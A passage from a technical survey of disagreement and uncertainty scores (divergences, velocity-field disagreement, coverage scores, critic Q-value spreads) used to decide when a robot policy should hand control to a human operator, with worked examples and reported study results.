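H(m) is the total uncertainty about the action when a coin flip picks the policy. The second term is the average uncertainty within each policy, and subtracting it leaves the part due to the policies differing. For the opposed pair this is 0.742 − 0.112 = 0.630, the Jensen–Shannon value in the table. This difference always equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence when the two policies have equal weights. Since KL(p‖m) = −H(p) − Σ p(a) ln m(a), and likewise for q, the last terms average to −Σ m(a) ln m(a) = H(m), so the average of the two divergences is H(m) minus the average of H(p) and H(q). *DISCO* (2025) proves the same for any number of models drawn with equal probability.

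The subtraction is why the score can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. When both policies go left or right of the flowerpot with probability 0.5, the total entropy is ln 2 and so is the average of the two policies' entropies, so the score is zero and the robot doesn't call the operator. Chakraborty, Weerakoon and colleagues (2023), in *RE-MOVE*, built a robot that asks people for help on this basis, partly because its laser scanner registers curtains and tall grass as solid obstacles. They rejected the entropy of a single policy's actions, which is also high where demonstrated routes cross and then continue in equally good directions. Their own score depended on the policies' input. In a simulated maze with new obstacles, an ensemble given the whole map was already uncertain at the start of the route, far from any obstacle. They therefore gave the robot only its immediate surroundings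 and its distance to the goal.

Another common score is the average KL over all ordered pairs of models, including each model paired with itself, which contributes zero. For two policies this average is J/4, so it is infinite whenever J is. The average is never smaller than the mutual information. For the opposed pair, the average is 2.22 and the mutual information is 0.63. Römer and colleagues use this inequality for policies that generate whole movements, where they have to estimate the KL.

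Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argue that pairwise KL, the larger number, is the more faithful measure because it treats each model in turn as possibly the true one. Mutual information measures how far each model is from the average of all models, as if the average were the truth. But the average may not resemble any plausible model. In the opposed pair, it gives 0.495 to each of two actions, which neither policy would do.

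They tested both scores with four kinds of ensemble on photographs that were either unlike the training images or naturally misleading. Pairwise KL did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but its advantage disappeared with the ensemble of different pre-trained networks, which was the one most like a pair of separately trained policies. With that ensemble, the chance that an unfamiliar photograph scored higher than an ordinary one was 0.718 for pairwise KL and 0.717 for mutual information. For misleading photographs, it was 0.880 for pairwise KL and 0.890 for mutual information. The experiment therefore gives little reason to compare two separate policies with pairwise KL, which can be infinite.

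A score from two policies is also lower, on average, than one from a larger ensemble, because each policy pulls the average further towards itself when there are only two. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the score from S models by S/(S − 1), which doubles the score for two models and raises it by a quarter for five. The correction is approximate and assumes that the predictions are close together, but an engineer who tuned a threshold on five policies and then kept only two would need a similar correction.

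Mutual information can also miss ignorance that both policies share, and no correction fixes this. If neither policy has learned anything about a situation and both assign equal probability to every action, the score is zero. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) concludes that mutual information measures conflict between models more than it measures ignorance. A low score therefore cannot show that the policies have learned what to do. An engineer could add a second trigger for high average entropy, but it would also call the operator about the flowerpot.

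### Policies of different sharpness

A policy is sharp if it puts nearly all its probability on one action. Differences in sharpness can dominate every score in the table. Compare these two pairs:

| | Total variation | KL(p‖q) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| (0.98, 0.02) and (0.60, 0.40) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.128 |

The lower row scores higher on every measure, and more than six times higher on Jensen–Shannon, even though its two policies prefer the same action and those in the upper row prefer different ones. Part of the higher score may be useful information, since the less certain policy may have learned from fewer doors of this kind. In *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, scores based on whole distributions tracked accuracy on artificially fogged images more closely than a comparison of top choices did.

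But sharpness also depends on training details that have nothing to do with the door. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a language model's entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 as supervised training went from one pass through the data to almost six. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding successful actions, often has a stronger effect. It raises the probability of actions that received above-average reward, which tend to be actions that were already probable, and the next round samples from this narrower distribution. The entropy of a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026) fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. On 54 situations from computer-use tasks, *ENVS* (2026) found lower action entropy in a policy trained by reinforcement learning than in the policy it started from. Entropy can also rise during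 training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs in which it grows until the policy acts almost at random, so two policies trained in similar ways may differ greatly in sharpness.

Reinforcement learning can cause two policies to trigger an alarm when either choice is harmless. Before training, both policies might pass a flowerpot on the left or right with probability 0.5 each, which gives a Jensen–Shannon score of zero. Afterwards, one might go left 99% of the time and the other right 99% of the time. Neither has become worse at passing flowerpots, but the score is now 0.637, close to its maximum. If both had come to prefer the left, the score would have stayed near zero.

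*Delta divergence* (2016) points out that actions neither policy favours can inflate KL in a similar way. Suppose both policies give driving forward a probability of 0.90. One gives nearly all the rest to stopping and only 0.0001 to backing away, and the other swaps these two probabilities. KL is then 0.69, although the policies agree about the action the robot will probably take.

A disagreement score may repeat what one policy's confidence already shows. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared copies of a small language model that differed only in how coarsely their weights were rounded. The disagreement between copies had a rank correlation of 0.832 with the model's own entropy, and it clearly improved the prediction of wrong answers for only four of nine rounded copies. Separately trained policies should differ in more informative ways, but it is easy to check whether their disagreement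 score rises and falls with the primary policy's entropy. If it does, the second policy is adding little information.

### Repairs and their costs

The usual remedy for unequal sharpness is temperature scaling, which divides a policy's raw scores by a constant T before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the distribution without changing the order of the actions. Suppose that when the sharper policy in the table gives an action a probability of 0.98, demonstrators choose that action only about 73% of the time. Setting T to 4 lowers 0.98 to 0.73. The Jensen–Shannon score against (0.60, 0.40) then falls from 0.128 to 0.009, below the score for the pair with different preferences.

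The engineer chooses T with demonstrations that neither policy trained on, which leaves fewer for training. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) first calibrates the probabilities of five networks, then uses their mutual information to decide which scans need human review. But a T chosen on familiar situations may not suit unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence can approach 1 far from the training data, and dividing every raw score by T only makes this happen farther away.

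A single constant also can't correct each policy's spread and the gap between policies separately. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two: an ordinary temperature applied to every model, and a constant that stretches or shrinks the distance between each model's raw scores and the ensemble's average. It chooses both to make the averaged prediction fit a calibration set as well as possible. In text classification, five models adjusted this way could outperform up to fifty adjusted with a single temperature. For a delivery robot, the calibration set would have to include some doors on which the policies differ. Where their raw scores are nearly identical, stretching the gap changes almost nothing, so the right amount of stretching can't be determined.

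An engineer can handle near-zero probabilities by mixing each policy with a small uniform one. Taking 1% of each policy's probability and sharing it equally between the actions prevents an infinite KL, but it also hides some of the differences that KL is useful for detecting. In the rare-action pair, KL(q‖p) drops from 0.148 to 0.073. Switching to Jensen–Shannon has a similar drawback, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe as trading sensitivity for stability. Merging actions that lead to the same result removes the problem of the unimportant alternatives, but somebody has to decide which actions are equivalent. If one of the merged actions is dangerous, the score no longer shows a difference between the policies on that action.

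Engineers who control the training can keep the policies from becoming too sharp by adding an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping several actions probable. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a bonus that is too small lets the policy settle early on one action, while one that is too large leaves it too random to make use of good actions. Anyone who adds a second policy to a finished commercial system cannot use this option, because the primary policy's training is already over.

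## Comparing robot policies that generate whole movements

The formulas for action probabilities need a list of actions to sum over or a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. Many vision-language-action policies have neither. SmolVLA, a small policy of this kind, outputs 50 consecutive actions of seven numbers each, so one movement is a list of 350 numbers. It does not calculate how probable any movement is. An engineer can still compare two such policies by how they build up a movement.

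### From noise to a movement

SmolVLA and many similar policies use flow matching. The policy starts with noise, a random value for each number in the movement, and changes these values step by step until they form a movement. Progress s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movement. At each step, a neural network receives the half-formed movement, the camera images and the instruction, and returns a velocity, the rate at which each of the 350 numbers should change. SmolVLA takes ten steps, adding a tenth of the velocity each time. The velocity field is the rule that assigns a velocity to every possible half-formed movement.

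To train the network, engineers take a demonstrated movement x₁ and some noise x₀ and mix them:

x = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁

As s grows, this mixture travels in a straight line from the noise to the movement, with velocity x₁ − x₀. The network learns to predict that velocity from the mixture alone. Many pairs of noise and movement could have produced the same mixture, so the network's best prediction is the average of x₁ − x₀ over all those pairs.

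Suppose the movement is a single number, how many metres to the right of a flowerpot the robot passes. Half of the demonstrators passed at +0.5 and half at −0.5. Noise that starts above zero then ends at +0.5, and noise that starts below zero ends at −0.5. A nearly finished mixture close to +0.5 almost certainly came from a demonstration that passed on the right, so the averaging does not steer the robot into the pot.

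### False alarms from several valid movements

The simplest way to compare two policies is to generate a movement from each and measure the distance between the movements. Suppose both policies have learned perfectly how to pass the flowerpot. If each starts from its own noise, they pass on different sides half of the time and are then 1 m apart, so the average distance is 0.5 m. At an unusual doorway with only one way through, the same policies might differ by 0.3 m because the demonstrations contained nothing like it. Any threshold low enough to stop the robot at the doorway will also stop it at half of the flowerpots, where it doesn't need an operator's help.

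Starting both policies from the same noise removes most of these false alarms, since identical policies then produce identical movements. Some remain because the policies may divide the noise at slightly different points. If one policy goes right for noise values above 0 and the other for values above 0.05, about 2% of noise draws lead them to opposite sides, producing a gap of 1 m even though they learned almost the same thing.

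### Deriving velocity-field disagreement

Römer and colleagues compare the two policies' velocities at the same partly generated movement, rather than comparing finished movements, and call the result velocity-field disagreement (VFD). Its derivation starts from the average pairwise KL divergence. This is an upper bound on the mutual information because the divergence from one policy to an average of policies is at most the average of its divergences to each of them.

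Calculating that KL directly would require the probability of each generated movement, which is too expensive with hundreds of numbers. Römer and colleagues instead follow how the KL grows as the movements form. At s = 0 both policies hold the same kind of noise and the KL is zero, so the final KL is the sum of all its changes along the way. A flow moves probability around without creating or destroying any, and from this it follows that

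dKL/ds = E[(u₁ − u₂) · (∇ln p₁ − ∇ln p₂)].

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two velocities, p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of half-formed movements at progress s, and E averages over the half-formed movements of policy 1. The gradient ∇ln p points in the direction in which the density of half-formed movements increases fastest.

Neither policy outputs this gradient, but the velocity determines it. Since x = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁ and u is the average of x₁ − x₀, the average noise still contained in x is x − s u. For Gaussian noise, the gradient is minus this average divided by 1 − s:

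∇ln p = (s u − x)/(1 − s)

When we subtract the gradients of the two policies, x cancels and only s/(1 − s) times the difference in velocity remains. Putting this into the growth rate and adding up over s gives

KL(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds.

The KL between two policies is a weighted integral of the squared differences between their velocities. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation σ, this integral gives the same result as the formula for steering angles. In the flowerpot example, identical policies have identical velocities, so the score is zero whichever side each sample takes. The score still rises if one policy has learned to go left and the other right, even though both are safe.

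In practice, the software computes the score in four steps.

1. It draws a small batch of noise and lets policy 1 turn it into movements.
2. At each step, it also computes the velocity that policy 2 would give for the same half-formed movement.
3. It squares the difference between the two velocities, multiplies it by s/(1 − s) and averages over the steps and the batch.
4. It repeats this along the path of policy 2 and averages the two results.

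The weight s/(1 − s) grows without limit as s approaches 1, but ten steps evaluate it only at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, where it equals 9. This keeps the score finite but can make it much smaller than the exact KL. For two one-dimensional Gaussian policies with standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the exact KL is 0.5d² and the ten-step sum is 0.498d² when σ is 1. If σ is 0.1, the sum is 39d² instead of 50d², and if σ is 0.01, it is 103d² instead of 5,000d². Very sharp policies therefore inflate this score far less than they inflate the true KL. But the score can also fall below the mutual information it was meant to bound, so it is safer for ranking situations than as a measurement.

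To monitor the robot while it works, Römer and colleagues leave out step 4 and use only four values of s. The primary policy has to generate its movement anyway, so the only extra work is running the second policy at those points. This shortened score approximates the KL divergence with the primary policy as the first argument, so it can miss a movement that only the second policy would make.

### Which tasks will go badly

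Römer and colleagues made each pair of policies by fine-tuning one base model twice on the same data in different orders. This method takes little compute, but one might expect it to produce policies that are too similar. They tested it with three general-purpose robot models on ten long household tasks in simulation. For each task, they averaged the uncertainty over a set of starting scenes and compared it with the primary policy's success rate. In the table, 1 would mean that success always fell as uncertainty rose, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

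| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD, two policies | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Variance between movements from the same noise, two policies | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Distance between movements from separate noise, two policies | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Spread of one policy's own movements | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

VFD ranked first for every model, although its lead for X-VLA was small and each figure comes from only three training runs. Scores based on separate noise did worse than those based on shared noise, as the flowerpot example suggests, but the scores also differ in other ways. Larger ensembles hardly improved the correlation, so two policies from one base differed enough to rank these tasks.

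### Catching failures during a run

A robot that can call an operator also needs an alarm that runs while it works. Römer and colleagues set a threshold for each task using only successful runs, then flagged a run if its score ever exceeded the threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that the alarm flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't flag. Flagging runs at random gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

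| Test | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block, simulation | 38% | 89% | 64% |
| Household tasks with altered scenes, simulation | 92% | 66% | 79% |
| Robot arm with unfamiliar objects nearby | 60% | 87% | 73% |

VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 72%, eight percentage points above the next-best method, logpZO, which measures how unusual the policy's internal representation of the scene is. VFD left 81% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58% for logpZO, which flagged unusual scenes that the robots often coped with.

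In the block-pushing test, the scenes were like those in training, but the policy had learned from only 50 demonstrations and failed in 80% of runs. VFD missed most of these failures. On the robot arm, it flagged 86% of failures when the task was to put a bowl on a plate, but only 30% when the task was to put a toy brick in a drawer and close it.

Many of VFD's alarms also came late. On the robot arm, its average correct alarm came after about 50% of the length of the longest run for that task, compared with 14% for logpZO. Römer and colleagues also used a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms, and on the robot arm logpZO scored 0.64 and VFD 0.58. An operator who has to prevent a dropped bowl might prefer logpZO's earlier alarms, even though many of its calls are needless.

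The share of needless calls depends heavily on how often the robot fails. The arm failed in 67 of 152 runs, far more often than a company would accept from a product. If a better robot failed in 5 of 100 runs and the alarm still flagged the same shares of failures and successes, it would flag 3 of the 5 failures and about 12 of the 95 successes, so four out of five calls would be needless.

### The price of more policies

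SmolVLA took 170 milliseconds to generate a movement on the computer that ran the robot arm. The next table gives the time each version of the monitor added.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two policies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two policies, one value of s | 72% | 49 ms |
| Two policies, one value of s, one sample | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a copy with random changes to its weights | 68% | 29 ms |

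Using two more policies raised the accuracy by five points but nearly tripled the added time. The arm took one second to carry out 15 actions before it needed a new movement, so even the slowest version was fast enough. A machine that has to react within a tenth of a second could not use it.

Using the altered copy in the last row avoids training a second policy, but it worked only with the right amount of change. Balanced accuracy fell below 46% when the changes were too large. Changing only the part of the network that generates actions also did poorly, with balanced accuracy of at most 62%. Training a real second policy is therefore safer when feasible.

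All versions of VFD need access to the primary policy's velocity field. An engineer who can see only the finished movements of somebody else's robot cannot compute VFD and has to compare sampled movements instead, even though this method raises false alarms.

### A coverage score from one policy

Two policies tend to agree where they had many demonstrations to learn from. Keller and colleagues therefore asked whether measuring the demonstrations' coverage directly would make the second policy unnecessary. Their score uses the list of numbers by which a trained policy represents a scene internally, called an embedding. They compute the embeddings of the scenes in the training demonstrations, and the score for a new scene depends on how close it lies to them:

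u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here z is the new embedding and Z is the set of training embeddings. The function k measures similarity and falls from 1 for identical embeddings towards 0 for distant ones. K holds the similarities between the training embeddings, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With a single training scene, the formula becomes 1 − k²/(1 + λ). The score is then almost 0 at the training scene, about 0.75 where the similarity is one half, and almost 1 far away. The formula does not include what the policy does or whether it succeeds.

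Keller and colleagues built two versions of the score. The backbone score uses the embedding that combines the camera images, the instruction and the robot's position, while the action score uses one from the part of the network that generates the movement. They compared both with two-policy scores, using SmolVLA on the same ten simulated household tasks and training everything three times. They scored the policies before adding any extra demonstrations and again after ten rounds of adding randomly chosen ones.

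A stronger policy stood in for the human operator. It shared the primary policy's design but had learned from demonstrations of all the tasks, and it succeeded in about 80% of runs. The primary policy succeeded in 24% at first and in about half after the extra demonstrations. Keller and colleagues ranked 500 starting scenes by each score and referred the most uncertain ones to the stronger policy. For every possible number of referrals, they measured the gain in success over referring the same number of scenes at random. They then divided this by the gain from the best choice of scenes in hindsight. A result of 0 means that using the score was no better than choosing at random, and 1 means that it matched the best choice.

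| Score | Policies needed | Correlation with task success | Referral gain across tasks | Referral gain within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Variance between movements from the same noise | 2 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Distance between movements from separate noise | 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Backbone score | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Action score | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
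| Number of training demonstrations for the task | – | 0.82 | 0.52 | – |

The single-policy scores did as well as VFD, and so did counting the demonstrations of each task. Before the extra demonstrations were added, seven of the ten tasks had none, and the primary policy almost always failed at them. It succeeded in 70–88% of runs at the other three. Any score that could tell these two groups apart did well. The high correlations that Römer and colleagues found with much the same set-up may therefore mostly show that VFD can recognise a task without demonstrations. That is still useful, because nobody can count the demonstrations for a task that the designers did not foresee, but it is much easier than telling a safe doorway from a dangerous one.

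The coverage scores also worked well for choosing what to demonstrate next. After 75 requests guided by the backbone score, the policy succeeded in 65.7% of runs, compared with 61.9% for requests guided by VFD and 54.7% for random ones. Part of the advantage may come from avoiding repetition. None of the requests guided by the backbone score duplicated a demonstration the policy already had, while the 75 guided by VFD added only 69 new ones on average.

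### Choosing between situations in the same task

VFD's referral figures, 0.48 across tasks and 0.07 within a task, slightly exaggerate the contrast because the first averages results from before and after the extra demonstrations, while the second uses only results from afterwards. After the demonstrations, VFD's gain across tasks was 0.31, still more than four times its gain within a task.

Chance accounts for much of the poor result within tasks. When Keller and colleagues ran the same policy three times from the same scene, it often succeeded in one run and failed in another. After the extra demonstrations, these differences between runs made up 44% of all the variation in outcomes, while repeatable differences between scenes of the same task made up only 20–25%. Even a ranking based on how much the stronger policy had actually helped in one run achieved only 0.27 when they tested it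 on the other two. No score could have done very well on this test, but VFD achieved only about a quarter of that 0.27.

Keller and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with larger differences between scenes. They trained new policies on all ten tasks, then reworded instructions, dimmed the lights, covered objects or blacked out the camera on the robot's wrist. The stronger policy's training had included such changes. Within a task, VFD and the backbone score now both reached 0.40, and the action score reached 0.46. Disagreement between two policies can thus pick out the right situations within a task if they differ visibly and the helper can handle them.

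The gain from referring scenes to the stronger policy depended on that policy as much as on the score. With the wrist camera blacked out, the primary policy never succeeded and the stronger one succeeded half the time. When something covered the target object, the stronger policy's success rate was nine percentage points lower than the primary policy's, so referring those scenes reduced success. Some changes, such as mild noise in the camera images, raised the scores but did no harm.

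VFD also missed some changes. When the sensor reading of the robot's hand position was off by 3 cm, VFD scored the altered scene higher than the original in only 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A coverage score that used only the robot's position and posture got every comparison right. Separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the robot's position could also help an operator decide where to look first, although Keller and colleagues did not test this with people.

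The study used only simulation and a single robot model. The stronger policy always started from the beginning of the task, so the results do not apply to a person who takes over partway through, such as when a bowl is already slipping from the gripper.

The backbone score took the least processor time, scoring the 500 scenes in 0.8 minutes, compared with 8.9 minutes for the action score and 38.8 minutes for VFD. In each round of new demonstrations, VFD needed 34.8 minutes to update the second policy and 9 minutes for scoring, while the backbone score needed about one minute in all. Over 15 rounds, VFD took 15 hours, including about four hours to train the second policy initially, and the backbone score took 15 minutes.

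These savings matter most for a company that retrains its robots often. The difference is smaller during operation. VFD took almost five seconds per scene in this comparison, but Römer and colleagues' shortened version added less than a tenth of a second on a newer processor. A coverage score also needs the original demonstrations and access to the policy's embeddings, so it is no easier than VFD to add to another maker's robot.

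### Sampling one policy twice

Comparing two movements generated by the primary policy takes even less computation. In *RESETTLE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a policy the same images and instruction twice with different noise and measured the distance between the two proposed paths of the robot's hand. If the distance exceeded a threshold at two decisions in a row, the software retrieved a similar moment from a successful demonstration, made one corrective movement towards it and returned control to the policy, all without human involvement. In simulated household tasks with seven kinds of altered scene, this trigger fired in 78–100% of failed runs and 9–43% of successful ones, depending on the kind of change. Because the processor generated both movements at once, the second added no measurable delay.

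In *WISER-RL*, Wong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used eight samples and called in a general-purpose GPT model to control the robot for the rest of the run. Their score is 1 minus the average similarity between two samples, where similarity is 1 for identical movements and close to 0 for very different ones. They prove that, after some smoothing, this score rises and falls with a form of entropy, so it measures how widely one policy spreads its movements. In four groups of simulated tasks, with the score averaged over time, a randomly chosen failed run had a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one in 79–97% of comparisons.

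Each score uses only one policy, so neither can measure disagreement about what the demonstrations imply. They mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty, including the harmless kind at the flowerpot. If a policy passes on either side with equal probability and great precision, half of all pairs of samples are alike and the score of Wong and colleagues is 0.5, which is below their initial threshold of 0.6. With three equally good routes, the score is 0.67 and the helper takes over needlessly. The same happens with two routes if the policy is less precise. For example, if two samples on the same side have a similarity of 0.75, the score is 1 − 0.75/2, or about 0.63.

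Chen and colleagues require two disagreements in a row, which filters out isolated coincidences but not repeated disagreements while a choice stays open. Suppose the robot makes four decisions before it commits to one side of the flowerpot, and the gap between the routes exceeds the threshold. Each decision has a 50% chance of producing one sample on each side, which counts as a disagreement, so the chance of at least two disagreements in a row is also 50%.

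Missing a mistake is more dangerous than calling the operator unnecessarily. A policy that has learned one wrong movement will propose it every time, and Chen and colleagues report that their trigger can miss mistakes about positions or instructions for this reason. A separately trained policy might have learned a different movement, in which case the two policies would disagree.

These triggers work as well as they do because a policy often spreads its movements more widely in unfamiliar situations, but the relationship between spread and unfamiliarity is loose. In the study by Keller and colleagues, the spread of one policy's samples had a correlation of 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations for a task when most tasks had none. Once every task had a few, the correlation fell to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for VFD. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the score fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 as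 the policy improved over nine rounds. The policy may have learned the tasks better, but the reinforcement learning used in its training may also have concentrated its samples on fewer movements.

Römer and colleagues compared VFD, which uses a second policy, with the spread of a single policy's samples on the same runs. In the simulated household tasks, the single policy's spread had a balanced accuracy of 75%, close to VFD's 79%. On the robot arm, its balanced accuracy was 54%, barely better than chance, because it flagged only 22% of the failures. VFD flagged 60% of them.

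## Comparing the value estimates of two policies

If one policy carries a parcel past a flowerpot on the left and the other on the right, comparing their action probabilities can give a disagreement score close to the maximum, even though the parcel arrives either way. Q-values can show whether such a difference matters, because they estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Comparing Q-values requires at least one critic, which is a network that estimates them, and most versions use one for each policy.

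### Three scores

Let Q₁ be the primary policy's critic and Q₂ the second policy's, and let a₁ and a₂ be the actions that the two policies prefer in state s. The simplest score is the gap between the two estimates for the same action:

G(a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)|

The relative spread is the standard deviation of an ensemble's estimates divided by the size of their mean. With two critics, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the relative spread is

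|Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)| / |Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)|.

The predicted loss is the amount each critic expects the robot to lose by taking the other policy's action:

L₁ = Q₁(s, a₁) − Q₁(s, a₂)
L₂ = Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, a₁)

The gap between the two critics' estimates can be large even when the predicted loss is zero. For example, both policies may choose "drive forward" while one critic estimates a return of 0.86 and the other −3. This is a good reason to call the operator, but comparing the actions would not detect it. The predicted loss cannot be large when the gap is small for both actions, because rearranging the terms shows that L₁ + L₂ never exceeds G(a₁) + G(a₂).

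The two losses can differ greatly. At the workshop with the plastic curtain, the primary critic might assign stopping a loss of 0.1 for the delay, while the second critic assigns driving forward a loss of 5 because it treats the curtain as a door. Since either critic could be right, a cautious engineer would use the larger loss.

### Harmless and costly differences

Suppose the primary critic estimates that the route left of the flowerpot is slightly shorter, so it gives that route a Q-value of 0.86 and the route on the right 0.84. The second critic reverses these values. If each policy always takes the action its critic values most, the total variation distance between the policies is 1, the maximum, but each critic predicts a loss of only 0.02 from taking the other policy's action.

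Now suppose both policies sample their actions. The primary policy swerves into the road with probability 0.05, and the second does so with probability 0.001. Both critics assign a value of 0.86 to staying on the path and −5 to swerving. The expected value of the next action is 0.95 × 0.86 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.57 under the primary policy and 0.85 under the second.

| | Flowerpot | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
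| Total variation | 1 | 0.049 |
| Best Q-value minus worst | 0.02 | 5.86 |
| Difference in expected value | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The policies that differ far less in their probabilities differ more than ten times as much in expected value. A general bound connects the rows of the table:

|Σ [p(a) − q(a)] Q(s, a)| ≤ TV(p, q) × [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)]

Turning one policy's probabilities into the other's means moving a total probability of TV from some actions to others. This changes the average value by at most TV times the difference in value between the best and worst actions. With only two actions, as here, the two sides are equal. With more actions, the bound can be much too high. If the robot at the flowerpot could also swerve into the road, the right-hand side would rise to 5.86, but the real difference would still be 0.02. A small total variation can therefore rule out a large difference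 in value, but the difference may still be small when the total variation is large.

The bound covers one decision, but small losses add up over a run. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard result that the difference between two policies' total returns is the discounted sum of their differences at each step. If the policies differ by 0.01 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total difference can reach 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the value of a delivered parcel. These results hold for true Q-values, which the critics only approximate.

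### Judging both policies with one critic

Li and colleagues used a single critic to choose between two driving policies. One policy had learned from human driving, and the other started as a copy of it and then learned to maximise reward. For each policy's action, the critic predicted a mean return and a standard deviation. The car followed the reward-maximising policy only when the calculated chance that its action was better exceeded a set level. In simulation, the car reached its destination in 91% of runs, compared with 83% before the second stage of training. That stage also included 950,000 more steps of experience, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the switching rule alone.

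An engineer could use one critic in the same way to value the actions of a commercial system that has no Q-values or doesn't expose them. Different actions that the critic rated equally good would not trigger an alarm. However, the engineer would have no second estimate for catching the critic's mistakes.

One possible trigger calls the operator whenever a single critic gives its two best actions similar values. In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues tested this trigger and three others on a simulated robot dog in 200 small mazes. They set each trigger to flag the 15% of states in which it gave the lowest confidence. The similar-values trigger flagged 67% of the bad actions, while the best trigger, which compared each Q-value with its own recent history during training, flagged 83%. The similar-values trigger did poorly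 where two similarly valued actions both led to the goal. It would make the robot call the operator at the flowerpot, for example, even though the choice there does not matter.

### Braking when ten critics disagree

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) used relative spread to decide when not to trust a simulated truck's choices. The 16 m long truck drove on a one-way, three-lane highway among 25 cars travelling at 15–35 m/s. Once a second, it chose one of ten combinations of acceleration and lane change. It earned up to 1 point per second for speed and lost 10 points for a collision.

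Ten critics learned from overlapping but different samples of the truck's experience. Each critic's estimate was the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training cancelled out the random network's output where there was plenty of data. The random output remained where there was little data, so the critics' estimates differed there.

After training, the truck followed a simple rule:

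1. For each action, compute the mean and relative spread of the ten Q-values.
2. Discard every action whose relative spread is 0.02 or more.
3. Take the remaining action with the highest mean.
4. If no action remains, stay in the lane and brake at 4 m/s².

Hoel and colleagues chose the limit of 0.02 because the relative spread of the chosen action had settled at about 0.01 in ordinary traffic. They then tested the truck in situations that its training had not included.

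In the first, a vehicle had stopped 300 m ahead, and slower traffic in the next lane prevented the truck from changing lanes. An ordinary Q-learning network braked too late and hit the vehicle. The ensemble's highest mean Q-value was for keeping the same speed, which would also have led to a collision. But as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200 m sensor range, the relative spread exceeded the limit and the truck braked hard. Braking at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s takes about 78 m, so the truck had plenty of room to stop.

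In the second case, the truck was behind a slow vehicle while a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. The ordinary network changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave the lane change the highest mean value, but with a relative spread above 0.025. Staying in the lane and braking gently had a relative spread of about 0.015, so the truck braked and overtook after the car had passed. A limit of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change, and a limit of 0.01 would have ruled out the gentle braking.

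Oncoming vehicles produced relative spreads above 0.2, ten times the limit. These results came from a handful of simulated situations, and the truck had no operator to call. Hoel and colleagues switched the rule off for their tests in ordinary traffic, so the results do not show how often it would brake needlessly.

### Asking for advice when critics disagree

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) used disagreement between critics to decide when a learner should ask for help. The learner's network had five output layers, or "heads", each of which estimated a Q-value for every action. The learner calculated the variance of the five estimates for each action and averaged these variances over all actions. If the average exceeded a threshold, an already competent policy chose the next action.

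Da Silva and colleagues tested their method on a small grid with a goal and several holes, and on the video game Pong. On the grid, it did better than advice at random times or no advice, and tied with "importance advising", in which the adviser steps in wherever its own best and worst Q-values differ greatly. That difference is the bracket in the bound above, and it measures how much a choice matters but not whether the learner can already choose well. In Pong, their method did better than all the alternatives. It used the least advice in both tests because requests stopped once the heads agreed.

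The score can be erratic for a robot with only two critics. With two heads instead of five, it sometimes jumped suddenly when the learner met new situations, while a hundred heads gave a smooth curve. Averaging the variance over all actions can also cause needless calls to the operator. If two critics agree about three sensible actions but differ by 2 on the value of driving into a hedge, the average variance is 0.25. That is above the threshold of 0.11 used on the grid, although neither policy would choose the hedge. Hoel and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each action separately.

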